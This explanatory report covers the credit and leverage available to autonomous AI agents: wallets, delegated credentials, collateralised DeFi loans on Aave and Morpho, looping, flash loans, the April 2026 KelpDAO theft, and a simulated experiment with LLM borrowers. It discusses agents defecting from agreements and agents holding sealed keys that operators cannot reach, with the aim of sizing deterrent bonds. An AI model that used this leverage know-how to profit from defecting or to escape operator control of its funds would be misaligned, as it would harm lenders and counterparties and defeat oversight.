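# Credit and leverage available to autonomous AI agents

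## How a software agent can borrow, and why it matters for the most it could gain

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions without a person approving each step. Some agents pay for data and computing time, shop for consumers or trade cryptocurrencies. An agent's operator is the person or company that runs it and answers for it. An agent can sometimes spend or trade with more money than it has, because someone lends to it or because a trading venue lets it hold a position larger than its deposit. Leverage, the usual measure of this, is total exposure divided by own capital, so a $5,000 position backed by $1,000 of the trader's own money has a leverage of five.

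How much an agent can borrow depends more on who holds the keys or the account, and on what a lender could seize, than on how clever the agent is. The amount also matters for safety. One proposed way to keep agents honest is a bond, a deposit that an agent forfeits if someone finds that it has broken an agreement. Setting a sensible bond requires an estimate of how much the agent could gain by breaking the agreement, and borrowing may increase that gain.

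### How an agent comes to control money

The most direct way for an agent to borrow is with a private key to an address on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common. Every balance on the ledger belongs to an address, and whoever has that address's private key, a long secret number, can sign transactions that move the balance. No bank or registrar issues these keys. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that control of a crypto wallet, the software or device that stores keys, depends on possessing the key and not on having an account in a verified person's name. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) calls the key a bearer asset, meaning that, as with cash, whoever holds it can spend the money, including a thief who has copied it. With a key, an agent can also use smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold assets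 and move them by fixed rules. Some smart contracts make loans without a loan officer.

A delegated credential gives an agent less. It lets the agent spend funds that someone else ultimately controls, usually up to a limit, and the issuer can revoke it. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase sells wallets for agents that work roughly this way. The product page for its *Agentic Wallets* describes caps on spending per session and per transaction, with the private keys kept in Coinbase's infrastructure, out of the language model's reach. Within those caps, according to Coinbase's documentation, the agent can hold and spend stablecoins (tokens meant to hold a steady value, typically one dollar) or trade them for other tokens.

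An agent may also work through an account in its operator's name, such as a company's bank account or card. Financial firms disagree about whether to allow this. In October 2026 JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab said within one week that outside agents cannot move customers' money, though authorised connectors may still read balances. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) adds that Schwab was blocking Meta's personal agent, Muse, dozens of times a week. A month earlier, the payments company Ant International had introduced a business account that an agent can hold. Ant checks the agent's identity, monitors it in real time and lets the business step in. Ant also covers all losses when a malicious prompt tricks the agent or the agent misreads an instruction, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports.

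The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that a wallet lets an agent act automatically but does not make it independent, because the operator can still shut down the model or the servers. That is right for most agents, but some deployments give the operator less control over the money. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes secure hardware in which an agent generates and seals its own keys, so that even the person who deployed it cannot extract them or sign in its place. The paper's example is Spore.fun, a system that began in 2024, whose agents hold their own wallets and launch tokens to fund their own operation. Shutting down such an agent would stop it from acting but would not by itself repay its creditors.

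### What a lender needs

*DeFi lending* (Aramonte, Doerr and colleagues, 2022), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, describes how banks traditionally screen borrowers by credit score, income and what they learn from a long relationship, and ask for collateral where screening is hard. Little of this works in decentralised finance, or DeFi, where smart contracts make the loans and the borrower is identified only by a cryptographic signature. Across banking and DeFi there are five ways to secure repayment, and an agent's access to credit depends on which of them it can offer.

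The oldest basis for lending is a borrower whom the lender can find and sue. It requires an identity check (often called KYC, for "know your customer") and gives the lender recourse, the right to pursue the borrower for more than any asset pledged. Software cannot be this kind of borrower. Courts do not treat an AI system as a legal actor, and Qu and colleagues note that liability typically falls on developers, deployers or operators. An unsecured loan to an agent is therefore either a loan to somebody behind it or a loan that leaves the lender with nobody to pursue if it isn't repaid.

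A lender who holds collateral, an asset it may take if the borrower does not repay, does not have to track anyone down to recover the debt. *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (2021) explains that DeFi lenders require so much collateral because a blockchain cannot compel a defaulter to pay, so the debt has to stay below the value of the deposit. *Liquidations* (2020) gives the example of a 125% collateralisation ratio, at which a borrower who wants $100 of the stablecoin DAI must lock up $125 of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The inverse of that ratio is the loan-to-value ratio (LTV), the largest loan per unit of collateral, which here is 80%. Aramonte and colleagues found minimum collateralisation ratios of 120% to 150% on the major platforms in 2022, or LTVs of about 83% down to 67%. *Performance Guarantees for Permissionless Lending* (2026) still assumes that every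 DeFi borrower must pledge more than the loan.

If the collateral loses too much value, it is sold to repay the lender. This forced sale, called liquidation, sometimes comes too late to cover the full debt. Aramonte and colleagues cite Venus, a lending platform where price manipulation led to more than $200 million of liquidations and more than $100 million of credit losses. Without recourse to the borrower's other assets, the lenders absorb the shortfall, or the platform covers it from any reserve it keeps.

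A flash loan also requires no collateral, because the borrower must repay it within a single atomic transaction, a blockchain transaction whose steps either all take effect or are all undone. If the repayment fails, the loan is undone as well.

A trader with a margin account puts down a deposit, and the venue lets it hold a position larger than that deposit. If the position loses money, the venue forcibly closes it before the losses can use up the deposit. This is how perpetual futures work, which are contracts that pay the change in an asset's price and have no expiry date. The venue never hands the trader any money, so it has little reason to pursue the trader, but if the price jumps past the closing point, the venue or its other customers can still take a loss.

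Lastly, a guarantor can promise to repay the agent's debt or pledge its own assets as security. The lender then has to assess the guarantor, and the agent's own standing hardly matters.

A lender that relies on a lawsuit must know whom to sue, and one that relies on a guarantee must know the guarantor. Collateral, atomic repayment and margin work the same whoever the borrower is. Law or company policy may still require an identity check, and an exchange may verify every margin customer even though the margin alone would protect it. The checks that financial firms now want for agents are mostly meant to trace the agent to a person or company. Gordon (2026) reports in *Know your agent* that Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, wants banks to ask who the agent is, whom it belongs to and who authorised it.

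### Money that can leave and exposure that cannot

Suppose an agent has $1,000 in ether. It could pledge the ether to a lending pool at an LTV of 75% and borrow $750 in stablecoins, which it can send to any address, convert into another token or spend on computing time. It could instead deposit the $1,000 at a futures venue and open a $10,000 position, which is tenfold leverage. A 5% rise in the price would then earn it $500, and a 5% fall would lose it the same amount. Unlike the borrowed stablecoins, the $10,000 can't be spent. The agent can withdraw only what remains of its deposit plus any profit.

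The $750 is spendable credit and the $10,000 is locked exposure. Statements about what agents "can borrow" often conflate the two, and the error can be tenfold or more. The same distinction applies within DeFi lending. As *Mitigating Decentralized Finance Liquidations with Reversible Call Options* (2023) explains, a borrower who has deposited 1.1 to 2 times the value of the loan may use the funds freely. A protocol that lends more than the collateral is worth has to keep control of the borrowed funds, because otherwise the borrower could take them and not repay.

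Repeated borrowing also makes a borrower's total debt larger than the amount they can spend. Aramonte and colleagues give the example of a borrower who posts $100 of crypto to borrow $80 of stablecoins, then posts the $80 to borrow $60 of another asset. The debts add up to $140, but only the last $60 is available to spend, and a borrower who kept it without repaying would lose $180 of collateral.

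| What assures repayment | Must the lender know who the borrower is? | Where the borrowed money can go |
|---|---|---|
| A borrower the lender can sue | Yes | Wherever the terms of the loan or card allow |
| Collateral worth more than the loan | No | Anywhere |
| Atomic repayment | No | Smart contracts on the same blockchain, until the transaction ends |
| Margin with forced closing | No, unless law or policy demands it | Nowhere; the position stays at the venue |
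| A guarantor | It must know the guarantor, or hold the guarantor's assets | Wherever the guarantor and lender allow |

### Own capital, borrowed capital and the largest gain

W is the agent's own capital, B is the capital it can borrow, and G is the most it could gain from one act of defection or exploitation. G depends on how much capital the agent can use, so it is G(W) without borrowing and G(W + B) with borrowing.

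W varies enormously between agents. Some have only what an operator gives them, while others earn money. Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding once its expected revenue at least covers its operating costs, and W grows only from any surplus. They mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and took in about $200 in a week. Terminal of Truths, a chatbot with a crypto wallet, had far more: it promoted a token called $GOAT until its own holding was worth over $1 million at market prices. However, a large holder of such a token could not count on selling at the quoted price or on borrowing much against the holding.

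How far B raises G depends on the opportunity. If a fault in a market pays 2% on up to $1 million put through it, an agent with $10,000 makes $200. If the agent can borrow another $990,000, it makes $20,000, less the cost of the loan. But an agent that holds $50,000 for a client could gain $50,000 by keeping it, whether or not anyone will lend to the agent.

The sum W + B is an upper limit on what an agent can deploy, and often a loose one. An agent that pledges its whole $1,000 for a $750 loan has $750 to deploy, although W + B is $1,750. Locked exposure doesn't help an agent that needs cash for a purchase elsewhere, but it can still raise G if breaking the agreement would move a price, because the agent could place a leveraged bet on that price beforehand.

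A bond deters an agent only if losing it costs more than defecting pays, which is why G needs to be estimated. In the market fault example, a $1,000 bond is ample against an agent limited to its own $10,000 but useless against the same agent with a large loan. The bond has to be even bigger if defection might go unnoticed. Some proposals for making agents accountable already include such deposits. Qu and colleagues suggest a limited legal status under which an agent could be sued and required to carry insurance or post a bond. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes that agents stake cryptocurrency against damages they might cause. Neither proposal gives a formula for the amount.

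### When the agent holds the funds itself

In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, first published in July 2025, Marino and Juels argue that it matters a great deal whether an agent has a payment card or a cryptocurrency key. Banks and payment companies can monitor a transaction, halt it, freeze the account and often reverse the payment. On a blockchain, they argue, no single party can do these things. They derive three dangers from this. An agent's harmful transactions become hard to stop or undo ("autonomy"); observers struggle to trace activity to a particular agent ("anonymity"); and because smart contracts pay out automatically, strangers will deal with an agent they have no reason to trust ("automaticity").

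The paper also lists conventional products from Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Stripe and Google that let agents shop on a consumer's behalf, and Payman, a developer tool that connects agents indirectly to bank accounts. It claims that access to ordinary currency does not create the same dangers, because financial institutions remain intermediaries.

Marino and Juels concede several gaps in their argument. Exchanges and custodial wallets can impose controls where crypto meets ordinary money, Ethereum has rolled back its ledger at least once, and some stablecoin issuers can freeze selected funds. The last gap matters most for borrowing because the typical DeFi loan pays out in stablecoins, so an agent that borrows them may be holding the one kind of crypto asset that a company can still freeze. The features that make an agent hard to stop also limit its borrowing. If nobody can freeze its account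 or trace its owner, no sensible lender will give it unsecured credit, so its loans must be small relative to its collateral or confined to a single transaction.

So an agent acting for a known operator borrows through different channels than an agent with its own keys. *AESP* (2026) similarly distinguishes agents that act as legally accountable extensions of a particular person from fully autonomous agents with their own wallets. It proposes a hybrid in which cryptography holds a fast-moving agent to limits that a human has set. An accountable agent can draw on its operator's credit through cards, bills due after delivery, and credit lines. Its B depends on the operator's finances and the agent's permissions, and the lender has someone to pursue if the debt goes unpaid.

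A company that signed a credit agreement owes the debt, but it is less clear whether it also owes for a purchase that its agent had no permission to make. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) records that no legally recognised framework exists for delegating payment authority to an AI agent, and the IMF's *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (2026) lists liability and the legal status of agents' actions as open questions.

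An agent with only its own keys has no such backing. It can borrow from collateralised pools and from margin venues that do not check identity, where B grows with W. It can also use flash loans, where B can be far larger than W but lasts for one transaction. An operator can give one agent both a company card and a wallet, and an estimate of G for that agent has to count both.

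## Aave and Morpho: loans against collateral with no identity check

An agent with only its own keys and some crypto can borrow from Aave, the largest DeFi lender. Aave is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum and other blockchains that pools some users' deposits and lends them to others. Morpho is a smaller rival that splits lending into many separate markets. Neither requires borrowers to identify themselves, so only collateral secures the loans.

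The pools are far larger than anything an agent is likely to own. Aave Labs' *Aave V4 is Live on Ethereum* puts Aave's share of decentralised lending at over 50% and its cumulative loans at more than $1 trillion. The value of the assets locked in Aave changes with crypto prices and depositors' confidence. *DeFi Lending: Returns, Leverage, and Liquidation Risk*, a Bank of Canada staff paper by Chiu and Danisman (2026), puts it at about $34 billion in July 2025. yyctrader's *Aave V4 Launches on Ethereum Mainnet* gives over $24 billion for the following spring. After a theft in April 2026, it fell to $14.2 billion before recovering past $15 billion in May, according to Parameter. Ether loans alone came to roughly $4.1 billion on Aave's main Ethereum market in August, according to TokenLogic's *[Risk Stewards] August 2026* (2026).

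### One loan, from deposit to liquidation

An agent that deposits $10,000 of ether receives tokens that represent the deposit and earn interest, and it can borrow other assets up to the loan-to-value (LTV) ratio for ether. Holders of Aave's own token vote on each asset's LTV ratio and on its liquidation threshold, which is normally slightly higher so that a borrower at the limit has some room. Aave also caps the total amount of an asset that users can supply or borrow, but these caps apply to the whole pool, not to each borrower, and some single loans are very large. In February 2026 Chaos Labs (2026), then a risk adviser to Aave, described the forced reduction of a position held by the firm Trend Research, which had pledged more than 600,000 ether against stablecoin debt.

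The interest rate depends on utilisation, the share of the pool that borrowers have already taken. The rate rises gently with utilisation up to a target level and more steeply after that, which attracts new deposits and encourages borrowers to repay. In April 2026, Aave set the curve for ether on its main market to add 2 percentage points by 94% utilisation and another 3 points between 94% and 100%. This emergency setting was mild compared with several smaller markets, where the rate at full utilisation had been 8.5% to 10.5%. An ordinary Aave loan has no due date. Interest accumulates, and the borrower can keep the loan open as long as the collateral covers the debt.

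Whether the collateral still covers the loan depends on a number called the health factor:

health factor = collateral value × liquidation threshold ÷ debt

In the example from Aave's *Health Factor* page, a user supplies $10,000 of ether with an 80% threshold and borrows $6,000 of GHO, Aave's own stablecoin. The health factor is 8,000 ÷ 6,000, or 1.333. It would reach 1 if the price of ether fell by 25%, reducing the collateral's value to $7,500.

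Anyone may liquidate a loan whose health factor is below 1. The liquidator repays some or all of the debt and takes collateral of the same value plus a bonus. The liquidator may repay at most half the debt if the health factor is above 0.95 and the collateral and debt are each worth at least $2,000. Otherwise, the liquidator may repay all of it. Competing bots do most of the liquidations. LlamaRisk's *[ARFC] Liquidation Protocol Fee Increase for WBTC, WETH, and wstETH* counts 14,006 liquidations on Aave's main Ethereum market between April 2025 and June 2026, in which liquidators seized about $1.05 billion of collateral.

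The terms can also change while a loan is open, so an estimate of what an agent can borrow holds only under the current settings. *DeFi Lending Reprices Risk as Liquidations Return* (Thompson, 2026) reports a September proposal to recalibrate the LTVs and thresholds for ether and bitcoin using a year of volatility and liquidation data. In an emergency, designated guardians can set an asset's LTV to zero, which stops new borrowing against it without calling in existing loans.

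### Shared pools and isolated markets

Someone who deposits ether in an Aave market helps fund every ether loan there, whatever collateral the borrowers have pledged. If one type of collateral collapses in value, the ether lenders share any shortfall that reserves don't cover.

Each Morpho market has one collateral asset and one loan asset. The market's creator chooses both, along with a price source, an interest rate formula and a liquidation loan-to-value ratio, and nobody can change these choices later. Creating a market needs no vote, but the formula and the ratio must come from lists that Morpho's governance has approved, with ratios of up to 98%. The ratio sets both the borrowing limit and the point at which the loan can be liquidated, so a borrower who takes the maximum has no cushion. In an 80% market, $100 of collateral supports $80 of debt, and anyone may liquidate the loan if the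 debt reaches $80.0001.

Morpho lets a liquidator repay the whole debt at once. The liquidator's bonus shrinks as the market's ratio rises. According to Morpho's *Blue Liquidation* page, the liquidator receives collateral worth 1 ÷ (0.3 × ratio + 0.7) dollars for each dollar repaid, up to $1.15. In the page's example, a borrower in a market with an 86% ratio has $100,000 of collateral, and interest has pushed the debt to $86,010. The liquidator repays the debt and takes about $89,780 of collateral, for a gross profit of $3,770. The borrower keeps about $10,220 of collateral, plus whatever it originally borrowed.

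| | Aave V3 | Morpho's variable-rate markets |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | None | None |
| Who sets the terms | Token holders and their risk managers, who can revise them | The market's creator, once, from approved options |
| Room between borrowing limit and liquidation | Yes, the threshold is above the LTV | None |
| Largest single liquidation | Half the debt, or all of it in worse or smaller cases | All of the debt |
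| Who bears a shortfall | Lenders of the borrowed asset in that pool, after reserves | Lenders in that one market |

Morpho also runs fixed-rate markets, where loans have a due date. If a borrower has not repaid by then, liquidators can close the entire position.

The two designs offer different amounts of credit for the same collateral. *A Controlled Case Study of Design Trade-offs in DeFi Lending Protocols* (Findra, Lapes and Homoliak, 2026) tested four lending protocols on a copy of Ethereum frozen at one moment, with a form of staked ether as collateral and the stablecoin USDC as the loan. Morpho allowed the largest loan, though the ranking could differ for another collateral asset. It left the lenders in each market to judge the risk. Aave's newest version, V4, moves partway towards separate markets. Users borrow through modules with their own risk settings, and a central pool gives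 each module a line of credit.

### Leverage by repeated borrowing

A borrower can use the loan to buy more of the collateral asset, deposit that, and borrow again. Traders call this looping. It leaves the borrower with a leveraged position in the asset, even though the original loan looks cautious.

Let W be the borrower's own capital and L the LTV. The first deposit is W and supports a loan of LW. The borrower converts the loan into collateral and deposits it, which supports a further loan of L²W, and so on. Total collateral is then

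W × (1 + L + L² + L³ + …) = W ÷ (1 − L)

and the debt is everything beyond the original W, or WL ÷ (1 − L). Leverage therefore approaches 1 ÷ (1 − L) and cannot pass it.

A borrower who starts with 100 of capital and redeposits each loan as collateral at an LTV of 80% can borrow 80, then 64, then 51.2, and so on. The borrower has about 295 of collateral after three rounds and about 457 after ten. The limit is 500 of collateral and 400 of debt, or fivefold leverage. The limit would be fourfold at an LTV of 75%, twentyfold at 95%, and in principle fiftyfold at 98%, Morpho's highest approved ratio.

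A small fall in price can trigger liquidation of such a position. At the limit, the debt is 80% of the collateral. If the liquidation threshold is 83%, the health factor is 0.83 ÷ 0.80, or 1.0375, and liquidation begins once the price has fallen by 1 − 0.80 ÷ 0.83, or about 3.6%. That fall costs the borrower 18 of its original 100. If a liquidator then repays half the debt and takes a 5% bonus, the borrower loses another 10. A borrower who had pledged the same 100 for a single loan of 40 would not face liquidation until the price had fallen by nearly 52%.

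The risk of a loan depends on the price of the collateral relative to the borrowed asset. A loan of stablecoins against ether is exposed to every move in ether's price. A loan of ether against staked ether (a token that represents ether earning a return for helping to run the network) is much less exposed, because the two prices normally move together. Lenders set higher LTVs for such pairs, and borrowers use them. EconoTimes' *LlamaRisk Proposes Aave Freezes Affecting $538.6 Million in Collateral* (2026) reports that on 9 November, borrowers on Aave had $279.4 million of collateral in osETH, a staked-ether token, against $256.6 million of ether debt. Treated as a single position, this is about $23 million of the borrowers' own capital with twelvefold leverage.

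### Why the loan adds exposure and not wealth

The 400 that the looping borrower raised in the example sits in the pool as collateral. If the borrower stops repaying, it gives up 500 of assets to escape a debt of 400, and so loses the 100 it started with. A borrower who doesn't loop and spends the first 80 elsewhere also leaves 100 behind. Selling the ether would have raised more cash, but the loan let the borrower keep the gain if ether rises.

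A loan from Aave or Morpho therefore does not let an agent invest more cash outside the pool than it could raise by selling its own assets, but it does magnify bets on prices. With fivefold leverage, an agent with 100 of its own capital earns 50 from a 10% price rise, before interest. To bet on a fall, the agent pledges stablecoins, borrows ether, sells it and hopes to buy it back for less. Such a loan can thus raise G for an agent whose misconduct would move a price. Leaving the loan itself unpaid is profitable only if the pool overvalues the collateral so much that the agent can borrow more than the collateral is worth.

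### What borrowers on Aave actually do

Chiu and Danisman looked for looping in the transaction records of Aave V3 on Ethereum, from its launch on 27 January 2023 to 6 May 2025. They counted it as looping when a user borrowed token B against token A, swapped B for more A within a day, and used the new A to borrow more B within the next day. By this test, looping made up about 20% of the volume borrowed ($22 billion of $103 billion) but only 8% of loans. Longer time windows gave similar results.

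Looking for this sequence probably misses some leverage, so the 20% is best read as a minimum. A borrower can use a flash loan to build the whole position in one transaction, and the records would then show only a single borrowing. A trader who spread the steps over several addresses would also go undetected.

Only 579 users fit the pattern, about 2% of those active. The paper classes 58% of them as large investors, against 33% of other users. Their positions were closer to liquidation, with a median health factor of 1.44 against 1.84, and the median looper was liquidated twice, against once for other users. An autonomous agent with a small wallet would be smaller than the typical looper, but nothing in the contracts stops it from following the same steps.

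Ten waves of liquidations accounted for around 80% of the value liquidated, and the largest, in August 2024, reached $258 million. A few borrowers often accounted for most of a wave. In December 2024, three users made up 81% of that month's wave. In the hour before each user's largest liquidation, changes in collateral prices caused about 84% of the deterioration in health factors, and changes in the prices of the borrowed assets caused about 11%. Accrued interest contributed about 4%, and the borrowers' own trades less than 1%.

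Chiu and Danisman estimate that borrowers lost 10% to 30% of the liquidated value. The lower part of that range is well supported, because the liquidation fee alone was 5% to 11% in each of the ten waves. The rest is the gain a borrower missed if prices recovered, measured at the highest price in the days that followed. Hardly anyone would have sold at that peak, so 30% is an upper bound rather than a typical loss.

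For lenders the record looked excellent. The paper compares Aave V3 in 2024 with the five largest banks in the United States and in Canada:

| 2024 | Major US banks (average) | Major Canadian banks (average) | Aave V3 on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loans | $886 billion | $569 billion | $6 billion |
| Loans as a share of deposits | 61.2% | 74.2% | 40.0% |
| Net interest margin | 2.48% | 1.69% | 0.64% |
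| Loans gone bad | 0.59% | 0.65% | 0.00% |

The zero in the last row includes only debt left over after a liquidator has taken all the collateral, whereas a bank counts a loan as non-performing while it may still recover much of the money. It also covers only a single year. In November 2022, a trader's failed $63 million bet against a token called CRV left an earlier version of Aave with about $1.3 million of bad debt, which Aave covered from its reserves. Those reserves later shrank relative to deposits, falling on V3 from about 10 cents per dollar supplied at the start to around 2 cents in 2025.

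### The KelpDAO theft of April 2026

A much larger test came on 18 April 2026, when a thief exploited the bridge that carries rsETH, a staked-ether token issued by KelpDAO, between blockchains and took 116,500 rsETH. The thief then deposited 89,567 of the tokens, valued at $221 million, in Aave and borrowed about $193 million, almost all in ether. Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) stresses that the lending contracts worked as designed. They did, but the design was the problem, because the contracts valued the stolen tokens at the usual price and the thief had no reason to repay.

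The theft left rsETH partly unbacked, and nobody yet knew which holders would take the loss. Aave modelled two outcomes. If all holders shared the loss equally, each token would lose about 15% of its value and the lending pools would face $123.7 million of bad debt. If only holders outside Ethereum's main chain bore it, bad debt would reach $230.1 million, and on Mantle, a smaller network, the shortfall would equal 71% of the ether lenders had supplied. Leverage made this worse because many other users had looped rsETH at LTVs of up to 95%, so even a 15% fall would erase the margin between their collateral and their debt.

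Meanwhile, borrowers had taken nearly all the ether in Aave's pools on five networks, so lenders to those pools could not withdraw. A $54 million reserve backed the ether pool on the main chain, but the people who had staked most of it had already given notice to withdraw. Aave's treasury held another $181 million.

The lenders appear to have escaped a lasting loss. Aave closed the thief's remaining positions on 6 May, which required a governance vote to change the price its contracts used for rsETH (The Block, *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions*, 2026). The collateral went to DeFi United, a rescue fund set up to restore rsETH's backing. Aave announced that no other users were affected (quoted in ForkLog, *Aave Liquidates Hacker Kelp’s Positions*, 2026). Parameter put the fund at about 10% short of its goal at that point. Outside money had covered much of the missing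 backing. *Aave's 25,000 ETH Contribution to Restore Kelp DAO's rsETH Backing* (Miller, 2026) describes a proposal for Aave itself to give 25,000 ether, about $58 million at the April price.

The finding of no bad debt in 2024 is accurate, but it is weak evidence of what happens in a bad year. In 2026, protecting the lenders took a vote and a collection among crypto firms, neither of which is part of the contracts. On Morpho, the separation of markets did limit the damage. Its chief executive, Paul Frambot, put the exposure at around $1 million in two markets (The Defiant, 2026).

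### Language models as borrowers

All of this evidence concerns borrowers in general, who are mostly people and conventional trading programs. *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (Li, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment in which language models acted as borrowers with simulated money. The experiment tested whether merely reordering the options on a menu could change how much debt a market takes on.

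Each simulated market had 15 borrowers, five running on each of three small models with freely downloadable weights (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B). Each borrower started with collateral tokens, a debt worth 25% to 55% of their value, and an instruction to be opportunistic, neutral or cautious. In each of 15 rounds, a borrower could "lever up" (borrow to buy more collateral, one turn of the loop described above), "delever" (sell collateral and repay) or hold. The rules capped new borrowing at 70% of collateral value and allowed liquidation once debt exceeded 80%.

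Li ran 24 such markets in 12 matched pairs. In one market of each pair, all the borrowers saw the three actions in the same order. In the other, Li spread the six possible orders across the borrowers. The order carried no information about prices or profits.

The order of the options still affected borrowing. Borrowers added an average of 5,559 USDC of net debt per market when "lever up" came first for everyone, and 1,792 when "delever" came first. The markets with "lever up" first finished with 58% more debt. The result was the most extreme possible in a randomisation test whose design Li had fixed in advance (p = 2/8,100).

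The borrowing cap removed only part of the effect. When Li replayed the models' requests under different rules, 41% of the difference in borrowing remained, compared with 93% of the difference in repayment. This is because the cap blocks loans that are too large, but no rule makes a borrower sell collateral before liquidation, so a reluctance to repay translates almost fully into debt.

No market had a liquidation or any bad debt during the runs. Li then calculated the effect of a hypothetical 30% price fall on the final positions, assuming borrowers did nothing as the price dropped. Lenders would have written off 630 USDC per market where "lever up" came first and 151 USDC where "delever" did.

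The markets that Li compared differed only in menu order, so the experiment supports a causal claim about menus. It says much less about how a capable agent would handle real credit. The Llama borrowers bought 86% of the tokens purchased on credit and the Qwen borrowers never traded, so the main result depends on the behavior of one or two small models. In tests without market news, two larger models, Llama 3.2 90B and Gemini 4 Argon, declined to trade in every valid answer. They did trade in a simulated market with news, where menu order shifted their debt about a quarter as much as it shifted the small models' debt. The market was also simpler than Aave because loans carried no interest and the cap valued collateral at the price in a thin trading pool, where the borrowers' own purchases pushed that price up. The experiment gave no one a chance to profit by defaulting or breaking an agreement,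 so it cannot help to estimate G.

In the paper's separate test of single decisions, putting "lever up" first instead of last raised requests to borrow by 29 percentage points under the original prompt. A revised prompt, which dropped an ordered list of actions and made it clearer that not trading was always allowed, cut the increase to 15 points. If thousands of agents borrow through the same interface, its wording could push them all in the same direction at once.

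### Morpho's interface for agents

In April 2026 Morpho launched Morpho Agents, a set of tools that lets AI systems such as Claude or Codex work with its markets. At launch, the tools worked on Ethereum and a related network called Base, and could look up market data, simulate a transaction and prepare it for a wallet. In Morpho's example, a user tells an agent to deposit 10,000 USDC in the highest-yielding vault, and the agent finds the vault, tests the deposit and passes the transaction to the wallet. As a reason for the launch, Morpho said that over 130,000 AI agents had registered identities on blockchains since January. It didn't say in the launch post how many agents had borrowed.

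Morpho has since expanded the tools and now hosts a public server with 43 functions, which any agent can reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside software. An agent can use it to prepare transactions that deposit collateral, borrow, do both in one step, repay a loan, or move a debt to another market. The server requires no account or access key. It returns each transaction unsigned and unsent, and the transaction has no effect until somebody with the wallet's key approves it.

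Whoever sets up the wallet decides who approves the loan. Base's integration, described on its *Morpho* page, bundles the prepared steps into a single request for the user's approval, so a person sees the loan before it happens. An agent that holds its own key could sign the same transaction by itself. Morpho's documentation is written mainly for setups in which a person approves the loan, and its *Get Started* page warns that the tools "aren't ready for production systems yet".

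The tools make borrowing easier but don't increase the credit available. Any program that could write a valid transaction could already borrow from Morpho on the same terms as everyone else. In a market that lends up to 86% of the collateral's value, an agent with $1,000 of ether can borrow no more than $860. If it borrows the full amount, it can be liquidated as soon as the price of ether falls.

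## Flash loans: large sums for the length of one transaction

A flash loan needs no collateral, so an agent with $1,000 of its own can borrow $10 million. It must repay the loan within the same atomic transaction. Nobody checks the borrower's identity or finances. Some lenders charge nothing, so the borrower pays only the network fee, which goes to the computers that process the transaction.

### Why a lender can trust a stranger

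To take a flash loan, the borrower first needs a smart contract that receives the money and carries out a fixed series of steps. The borrower then sends one transaction, in which the lender's contract pays out, the borrower's contract uses the money, and the lender's contract collects the repayment. If the repayment falls short, the whole transaction fails and every balance, including the lender's, stays as it was.

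Suppose an agent borrows $10 million at a fee of 0.05%, buys a token on one exchange and sells it on another for $10.02 million. It repays $10.005 million and keeps $15,000. Now suppose the price moves just before the transaction runs, and the sale would bring in only $9.9 million. The agent can't repay, so the network undoes the purchase, the sale and the loan, and the agent loses only the network fee. *Risk-Free Uncollateralized Lending in Decentralized Markets* (Mandin, 2025), a Bank of Canada discussion paper, points out that users owe this fee even when a transaction fails.

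An early essay, *Flash Loans: Why Flash Attacks will be the New Normal*, describes two risks that lenders normally face. The borrower may default, or the lender may have too much money out on loan when it needs cash. A flash loan removes both risks because the money is back before any other transaction can run. The lender could still lose money through a fault in its own software.

The developers of Marble, a lending project on Ethereum, proposed flash loans in 2018. Aave made the first one on 17 January 2020, for $33.10.

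### Basic loans, flash swaps and flash mints

In a basic flash loan, the borrower takes a token from a pool of deposits and returns the same token. The loan can be no larger than the amount of that token in the pool, which at a lender like Aave is whatever ordinary borrowers have not already taken. When borrowers emptied most of Aave's ether pools after the KelpDAO theft in April 2026, hardly any ether was left there for flash loans.

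A flash swap comes from a decentralised exchange, which uses smart contracts to trade tokens from shared pools. The borrower can take one token and repay in another, as long as the pool ends up with at least as much value as before. *EIP-3156*, an Ethereum technical standard for flash loans, notes that this can save the borrower a conversion. Exchanges also hold many more kinds of token than lenders do. The loan is again limited to the amount of the borrowed token in the pool.

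In a flash mint, the issuer of a token creates new units for the borrower and destroys them on repayment, so no pool is needed. MakerDAO's governance sets the maximum for its stablecoin, DAI. An issuer that sets no maximum is limited only by the largest number the software can handle, 2²⁵⁶ − 1. Even with a trillion newly created DAI, a borrower could buy no more ether than the exchanges hold.

| Design | Source of the money | What the borrower returns | Limit on size |
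|---|---|---|---|
| Basic flash loan | A pool of deposits | The same token | Amount of that token in the pool |
| Flash swap | An exchange's trading pool | Any mix of the pool's tokens of sufficient value | Amount of the borrowed token in the pool |
| Flash mint | New tokens from the issuer | The same token | The issuer's ceiling, if any |

A borrower can also take several flash loans in one transaction, so an agent can borrow up to the total available from all the lenders on that blockchain.

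### Fees and available sums

Enso, a service that assembles blockchain transactions, lists several lenders' fees as of September 2026 in its *Flashloans* documentation. Morpho and Dolomite charge nothing, while Uniswap V3, a decentralised exchange, charges 0.05%, 0.3% or 1% depending on the pool. Aave's *Flash Loans* gives a starting fee of 0.05%, which token holders can change by vote. According to Spark's *Flash Loans*, SparkLend's starting fee was 0.09%, which can also change by vote. On Sui, a blockchain separate from Ethereum, the exchange DeepBook charges no fee, according to Sui's *Flash Loans*.

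| Lender | Fee | Cost of borrowing $100 million, before the network fee |
|---|---|---|
| Morpho, Dolomite, DeepBook | None | $0 |
| Aave V3 | 0.05% at launch | $50,000 |
| SparkLend | 0.09% at launch | $90,000 |
| Uniswap V3 | 0.05%, 0.3% or 1% | $50,000, $300,000 or $1 million |

Aave's flash loan is expensive for the time it lasts. The $50,000 fee on a $100 million loan would cover nearly four days of interest at 5% a year for someone borrowing the same amount against good collateral. But a flash loan requires no collateral, and the borrower owes the fee only if the transaction succeeds.

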